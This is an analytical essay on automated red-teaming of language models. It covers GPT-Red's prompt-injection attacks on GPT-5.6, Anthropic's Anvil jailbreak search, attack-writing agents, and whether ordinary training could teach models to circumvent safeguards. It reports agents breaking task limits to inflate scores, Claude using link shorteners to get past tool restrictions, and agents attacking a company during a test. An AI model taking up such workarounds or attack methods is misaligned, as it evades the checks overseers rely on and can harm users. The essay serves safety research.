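OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports results for direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect ones, which are hidden in outside material.

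| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red on the competition scenarios, with queries to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% |
| Indirect injections kept out of training, depending on the test | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition | None, after a check of one misgraded case |

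The 0.05% success rate, or one success in 2,000 attempts, applies only to direct injections. Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning work by making the target mistake planted text for its own notes. They succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, so the fall to 4.1% is a large improvement.

For the competition scenarios, The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a more exact success rate of about 3.8% and points out that the chance of a success grows with repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 5% at a success rate of 0.05%. However, OpenAI ran this test without its products' other safeguards, so real attackers should do worse.

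MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that, of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. The article says that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a long exchange with the target and not yet very good with images. OpenAI's paper says that GPT-Red has had less training on both, and on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6's good results against GPT-Red are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a patient human attacker in a long conversation.

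OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and didn't become safer by refusing legitimate requests. If that is right, the tradeoff seen in the smaller studies can be largely avoided, at least for prompt injections. That seems plausible because an agent can ignore a planted instruction and carry on with the user's task, whereas a chatbot often has to decide whether to answer.

### Do the gains extend to new attacks?

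There is some evidence that a defender can learn a general rule, such as never taking orders from a web page, instead of learning to recognise particular attacks. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole groups of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 still resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Self-RedTeam's improvement against PAIR is similar evidence, since PAIR was not used in training.

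The opposite view is that the defender improves mostly against the kinds of attack it has practised on. GPT-5.6 almost never failed on GPT-Red's direct injections, but it failed nearly half the time in at least one of the tests with unfamiliar material. AdvGRPO's best defender failed against 4.7% of the HarmBench attacks but 24.0% of the DAN attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests this happened because the attacker had come to use only a few ways of framing a request, so the defender trained against little else. X-Teaming's continued success against Self-RedTeam fits the same pattern.

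Both views seem partly right. Defenders learn more than a list of attacks, but their protection weakens as attacks become less like those in training. Two of the tests are also less demanding than they appear. The attacks that OpenAI held out came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on other attacks from the same model. The human attacks that all failed against GPT-5.6 had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, so they were already fairly weak.

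### Who moves last

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5 before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its drafts, so the result of under 4% comes from a test against an adaptive attacker. But GPT-Red's weights stayed the same, and none of the figures above comes from an attacker retrained against GPT-5.6.

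OpenAI measured how often the attacker from before the hardening succeeded against the hardened defender. Robustness to renewed pressure depends on the highest success rate that any attacker could reach by training against the hardened defender within a given budget. The earlier attacker is one of those possible attackers, so the measured rate is only a lower limit on that highest rate.

Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and the attacker relies on three of them. If retraining closes those three, the old attacker's success rate falls to zero. It would also fall to zero if the model had only ever had three weaknesses. Testing with the old attacker can't distinguish the two cases, but training a new attacker against the repaired model probably could, because in the first case there are seven weaknesses left to find. The difference in success rate between attackers trained against a model and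 those that weren't can be very large, as it was for RL-Hammer attackers on GPT-5.

If the attacker and the safeguard were in an exact equilibrium, it wouldn't matter which was trained last, because neither could gain from more training against the other. Otherwise, the one trained last has an advantage, and a test run right after that training will overstate its strength.

The smaller experiment in OpenAI's paper gives some evidence about the effect of another round of training. OpenAI saved copies of the attacker and defender at several points in training and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at beating every saved defender, so a defender that held up against the attacker from its own stage of training usually did worse against later ones. GPT-5.6 is in the same position as the newest defender, since there is no later attacker to test it against.

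Something similar happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's models. The company had been training them on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the announcement). GPT-Red then trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and found working attacks on all of them. So the earlier hardening did not withstand an attacker that could practise on the hardened models. GPT-Red had much more computing power than its predecessors, so this wasn't a test at equal strength, but outside attackers will also get stronger.

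Other studies come closer to a proper test. In Active Attacks, new attackers kept beating the repaired target for several rounds, and Tava's attacker often still beat a defender that was learning from its attacks. SR-Agent's defender did best, resisting most attempts by new attackers trained against it, although it had not been co-trained. Retraining the attacker therefore doesn't always restore its success, at least within the budgets researchers have tried.

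A good test would freeze the hardened model and train at least two attackers against it, one starting from the old attacker and one from an untrained model. The old attacker is more skilled, but it may have almost stopped writing the kinds of attack that would now work. The test should also report how many queries each attacker needed. If a new attacker eventually reaches the old success rate but needs a hundred times as many queries, the hardening still helps, especially when the developer can limit queries or ban accounts.

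The remaining success rates give a rough idea of how hard it would be to train a new attacker. On direct injections, where the rate is 0.05%, a group of 12 independent attempts would contain a success only about 0.6% of the time, so an attacker with an all-or-nothing reward would probably make little early progress. On the competition scenarios, where the rate is 3.8%, about 37% of groups would contain a success, so the attacker could start improving almost at once.

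OpenAI expects the contest to continue. It plans to train stronger attackers on its more robust models, which can work only if those attackers still succeed sometimes. GPT-Red has also found new kinds of attack. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that simulated agents had copied an injection into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI plans to train future models against this attack, so the defender would again be the last to adapt.

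## What direct reward shows about search, human attackers and ordinary training

People can also attack a safeguard by trying repeatedly by hand, and a program can search for attacks without changing any language model's weights. If these methods beat the same safeguards that reinforcement learning does, the safeguards probably fail mainly because attackers keep selecting whatever works, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that. Ordinary training also selects whatever earns reward, so developers may learn something about it from the attacker experiments.

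### A small selector and a fixed attacker

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) left the attacker model unchanged and trained a small program to choose its instructions. For each attempt, the program picks a request and a tactic from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics, and the attacker combines them into an attack. The program learns from the judge's verdicts which kinds of combination tend to work. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning that adjusts only about 2,200 numbers, compared with billions in a language model.

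The table compares this selector with random choice from the same collection. The broad setting encourages the selector to explore, while the focused setting makes it favour combinations like those that have already worked. The last column gives results for a focused selector that trained on one of the first two targets and then attacked the other without further learning.

| Target | Random choice | Selector, broad | Selector, focused | Selector trained on the other target |
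|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% | not tested |

Against Llama 3 70B, the focused selector got five times as many successes as random choice in about the same running time. It also became repetitive, much as trained attackers do. Its 4,500 successes used 1,052 different harmful requests, whereas the 876 random successes used 864. In the broad setting, the successful attacks were about as varied as random ones.

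Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's classifier, both set the reward and counted these successes, so the selector may have partly learned which combinations fool the judge. Zymet and colleagues also tested the selector on HarmBench with a different classifier as the judge. The selector reached 93.4% of the goals against Llama 3 70B and all of them against Mistral 7B, but it could try each goal up to 150 times. If the goals were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would be enough to reach 93.4%. The scores for competing methods came from earlier publications, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*.

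### Agents that write attack programs

In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents write programs that generate attacks. An agent starts with more than 30 published programs and their scores, writes a new version, tests it and repeats. The programs need access to the target's internals, so they work mainly on models with public weights.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The agents' best program got it to label 80% of 40 unseen weapons-related requests as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best published program. A separate run reached 75%. The researchers chose each run's best program by its results on those same 40 requests, which inflates the scores a little, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

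This is direct evidence about a safety classifier, but the test checked only the classifier's label. A target model behind the classifier might have refused the request or been confused by the text the program added. The 80% is therefore the rate of getting past the classifier, and the rate of getting useful harmful answers could be much lower.

The agents also developed programs on three unrelated models, with the task of making each model produce random strings of text. The best of these programs then made Meta-SecAlign-70B print a particular word, which was the only goal, in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published program after tuning. No language model's weights changed in either experiment, and the agents mostly recombined published ideas.

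### Anvil and the human testers

Anthropic's Anvil tests stronger safeguards with sustained automated attacks. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as a system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks on its own and to design better safeguards. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives Anthropic's figures. Several Claude sessions attack in parallel and adjust their requests to the target's replies. The news report does not mention training the attacker.

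Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers in three areas. One was hidden reasoning, which a model writes before its answer and which classifiers are meant to keep from users.

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier | In one contest, 430 hours over seven weeks produced a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three | More severe jailbreaks in 23 of 24 pairings and a tie in the other, typically within 24 to 48 hours |
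| Hacking tasks, 24 pairings of task and model | Tried 22 pairings, with 2 successes that met the rules | Succeeded in all 24, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Leaks of hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

In the hacking test, the human teams reported 11 successes, but in nine of them they had used less protected models to write or run some of the code. Anthropic counted only successes in which the protected model did all the work.

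The request counts for hidden reasoning compare each side's first success, which depends heavily on luck. A more informative comparison is how much each side had achieved after the same number of requests. The human attackers got their first substantial leak after 102,200 requests, and after that many Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe.

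Anvil may also have had better information than an outsider would. It completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75 on a similar budget. One difference was that Anvil had a tool for probing the classifier's scores, which companies don't normally show to users.

The human testers still found more kinds of attack than Anvil did. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, of which the testers had used 48 and Anvil 36. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 strategies they shared, so it seems to have been better at carrying out strategies than at finding all of them. GPT-Red may likewise miss kinds of attack that people would find.

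A safeguard's record against human attackers is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against automated search. According to UK AISI, the earlier Constitutional Classifiers had allowed only one full success in more than 3,700 hours of human attacks before the institute's automated method beat them. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack in more than 1,700 hours of testing got the newest system to answer all eight target questions in full detail. However, Anvil's results suggest that an automated attacker could do better than those testers.

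The safeguards did increase the number of messages Anvil needed. Most hacking tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without them and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and the largest increase was 28-fold. After Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

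A static test made the improvement look larger. When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a factor of nearly 80, while Anvil needed only three or four times as many requests as before. Real attackers seem to have been less persistent than Anvil. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period, so these drops weren't due to the classifiers alone.

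Less specialised searches have done much worse against Anthropic's models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. The models blocked nearly all the static disguises. The best adaptive search beat Opus 4.8 on just over 11% of the requests. A tester who used only these attacks would think such safeguards were much stronger than a tester who used Anvil would.

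### What training adds

None of these searches required retraining the attacker's language model, and neither did the search that Nasr and colleagues used against ordinary classifiers. Reinforcement learning therefore isn't necessary to break many current safeguards. It may still be more efficient than search, as Yin and colleagues found when they compared PISmith with search methods. But nobody appears to have compared a trained attacker with Anvil on the same classifier and with the same budget.

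The clearest benefit of training is that later attacks need fewer attempts, as Slingshot's did. A search that starts from scratch has to make its failed attempts on the real target, where the company may notice them.

Training can also let an attacker apply what it has learned to new goals and targets, though a search that keeps a record can do some of this too. The selector in Adaptive Instruction Composition worked on a second model without retraining, although on Llama 3 70B it was much less effective than one trained on that model. The agents in *Claudini* produced programs that worked on new models, but the programs would have to be run again for each target. Anthropic saved 79 task-strategy combinations that had worked before, which cut the time for an Anvil evaluation from about a day to three hours.

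Model weights are a more flexible record than a list of past successes because they can store a style of attack that nobody has described. Ordinary training also works by changing the weights, so an agent that finds a workaround once by luck can learn to use it regularly if the reward favours it.

### From attackers to ordinary training

The case for applying the attacker results to ordinary training can be put in three steps:

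1. A safeguard that fails against an attacker rewarded for beating it has weaknesses that training can reach.
2. Ordinary training may reward a goal that those weaknesses help the model achieve.
3. Ordinary training may therefore find the weaknesses and reinforce their use.

The claim about reachable weaknesses is sound if the successes were real, but which weaknesses a model can reach depends on the starting model and the task. For example, an attacker might beat a classifier by presenting requests as fiction. A model learning to fix software has little reason to write fiction, so it may never find that weakness. But it may run commands or edit files, which can expose weaknesses that an attacker targeting a chatbot would never find. A safeguard's failure against an attacker is therefore good evidence that the safeguard has weaknesses, but weaker evidence about which ones another model would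 find.

Safeguards and restrictions sometimes get in the way of a rewarded goal. In one *Claudini* run, an agent had to improve the scores of attack programs within fixed limits. After it ran out of legitimate improvements, it exceeded the permitted length of the attacks and reused earlier solutions. Its score on the practice case improved greatly, but the programs did no better on unseen cases. Nobody had asked the agent to break the limits, and no weights changed during the run.

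Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked.

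These cases make it plausible that a workaround can help a model with its task. They don't show that ordinary training caused the behaviour, because a capable model might think of a workaround without having been rewarded for one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes earlier break-ins by Claude partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, but that doesn't explain how the model became willing.

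### How much a small link matters

Whether ordinary training will reinforce a workaround depends on how closely the reward is linked to getting past the safeguard. Let s be 1 if an output gets past the safeguard and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be the average of s, which is the success rate. Suppose that one small training step multiplies the probability of each output by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is a small number. The success rate then changes by

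ΔS = η Cov(r, s)

Cov(r, s), the covariance, measures how far the reward and s rise and fall together. Because s is either 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form:

Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the current success rate, r₁ is the average reward of outputs that get past the safeguard, and r₀ is the average reward of the rest. If r₁ is no higher than r₀, training doesn't favour outputs that get past the safeguard.

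An attacker with direct reward has r = s, so r₁ − r₀ = 1 and the covariance is p(1 − p). If the reward is for something else but has the same standard deviation as s and a correlation of 0.1 with it, r₁ − r₀ is 0.1 and the success rate grows a tenth as fast. The table shows the values when p is 2%.

| Reward | r₁ − r₀ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward for circumvention | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Other goal, correlation 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00196 |
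| Other goal, no correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Other goal, correlation −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.00196 |

The success rate falls in the last row. This could happen if a system ended a task whenever an agent went around the filter, so that the agent lost the reward. Ordinary training can therefore make circumvention either rarer or more common.

A weak positive link between reward and success may only delay the failure, because ordinary training runs can be long enough to make up for it. If r₁ − r₀ stayed constant, each small step would add about η(r₁ − r₀) to ln(S/(1 − S)), the log odds of success. Raising the success rate from 2% to 50% requires an increase of 3.9. With η = 0.1, that takes about 39 steps with direct reward and 390 with a correlation of 0.1. These steps are idealised and don't correspond to rounds in a real run, so the tenfold ratio is more useful than the counts themselves.

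### Why the link changes

The formula holds only for a small step, because r₁ and r₀ are averages over what the model currently writes, and both change as training changes the model.

In the earlier example, a filter blocks certain commands for a coding agent. Suppose half the agent's tasks require a blocked command, and it writes correct code with probability c on any task. It completes a task with probability c if it gets around the filter, but only c/2 on average if it doesn't, because it can then complete only the tasks that don't need a blocked command. Getting around the filter therefore raises the average reward by c/2, which is 0.05 for a beginner with c = 10% and 0.45 for an expert with c = 90%. The pressure to get around the filter grows ninefold as the agent gets better at coding, although the filter and the reward function stay the same.

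Similarly, the *Claudini* agent broke the limits only after it had run out of legitimate improvements. The link can also weaken if the coding agent discovers a permitted command that does the same job, because getting around the filter then no longer helps. A developer who measures the link early in training therefore can't assume it will stay the same.

The formula also treats every output separately, while a network generalises across them. Suppose an agent completes half its tasks without touching the filter. An attempt to get around the filter works 2% of the time and otherwise ends the task with no reward. Successful workarounds earn 1, which is more than the average of 0.5 for ordinary work, so the formula predicts that they will become more common. But attempts as a whole earn only 0.02 on average. If the network can't distinguish in advance which attempts will work, training will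 probably teach it to stop making them. This doesn't apply to an attacker model, which has no legitimate work to do instead.

### Overoptimised reward models

Researchers have measured a related kind of indirect pressure in reward models. These are trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and developers use their scores as rewards in ordinary training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton took one large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score highly on one of the imitations.

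At first, the true score rose along with the imitation's score. With enough optimisation, the imitation's score kept rising while the true score fell. Nothing in the reward asked for worse answers, but some worse answers got high scores because of the imitation's errors. For reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed the formula

d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger imitations generally gave higher peaks.

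The covariance formula helps explain why the true score rises and then falls. While the imitation score and the true score are positively correlated among the answers the model currently writes, a small step towards a higher imitation score also raises the true score. The covariance is about zero at the peak and negative beyond it, so further small steps towards a higher imitation score then lower the true score.

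Later work found the same problem in other settings, along with some ways to reduce it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models and gave less credit when they disagreed. Together with a small KL penalty, this prevented the decline in the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Wang's experiments with judges of maths solutions are a more recent example.

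Selection can cause the same trouble without reinforcement learning. Skye and Eam had an AI agent repeatedly design safety training for a small model whose refusals had been removed. The agent picked the version that scored best on practice questions without raising needless refusals by more than five percentage points. On unseen questions, the chosen version reduced harmful help from 470 of 663 judgments to one, but needless refusals rose from zero to 7.2%, over the limit.

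Most safeguards probably face weaker indirect pressure than there is in the overoptimisation experiments. In those experiments, the imitation's score is the reward, so an error in the model's favour always raises the reward. A filter on a coding agent's commands affects the reward only when it gets in the way of a task. The experiments show that optimisation can damage something the reward doesn't measure, but their curves don't predict how quickly a filter would fail.

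### Where the comparison breaks down

Attacker experiments probably overstate the pressure that most ordinary training puts on a safeguard. All of Slingshot's roughly 118,000 training conversations were attempts to make a target break its rules, whereas a coding agent might run into a filter in one task out of a hundred. The attacker can also fail any number of times, and it gets quick feedback on whether each attempt worked. An agent on a long task may get only one reward at the end, which is weak evidence of whether a workaround in the middle helped.

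Researchers also give attackers a head start. They tell the attacker what to aim for, sometimes describe the defence to it, and may select tasks on which an untrained model already succeeds occasionally. Without this help, a model in ordinary training might get past the safeguard so rarely that training never reinforces a workaround. Anvil's developers found that Claude's own safeguards, if left on, blocked up to 97% of Anvil's attack sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A model with intact safety training may likewise seldom try to get past a safeguard.

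In other respects, ordinary training could weaken a safeguard more than a separate attacker does. When a separate attacker practises on a target model, the target's weights stay fixed, so its refusal training can't weaken during the run. When the safeguard is part of the model being trained, each update can weaken it. A separate classifier avoids this because its weights don't change, although the model can still learn to write things the classifier misses.

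A model may also find weaknesses in its own safeguards more easily than an outsider could. OpenAI let its Atlas attacker see the target's private reasoning to give it an advantage over outside attackers, and a model in training produces that reasoning itself. An agent might also be able to read a filter's code or logs if they are on the same system.

Finally, the pressure in ordinary training can last longer and come from a more capable model. Most of the published attackers trained for hours or days, although GPT-Red is an exception. Anvil generally succeeded more often when it used a stronger version of Claude, and a model in ordinary training gets stronger as the run continues. If the tasks also get harder, legitimate methods may fail more often, which makes a workaround more valuable.

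Developers could measure some of this during their training runs. On tasks where a safeguard gets in the way, they could compare the average reward of attempts that got past it with that of attempts that didn't, and repeat the comparison as training goes on. They would need an independent way to detect workarounds, since a successful one would appear as harmless in the safeguard's own records. They would also need to include failed workarounds, because those affect whether the model learns to keep trying.
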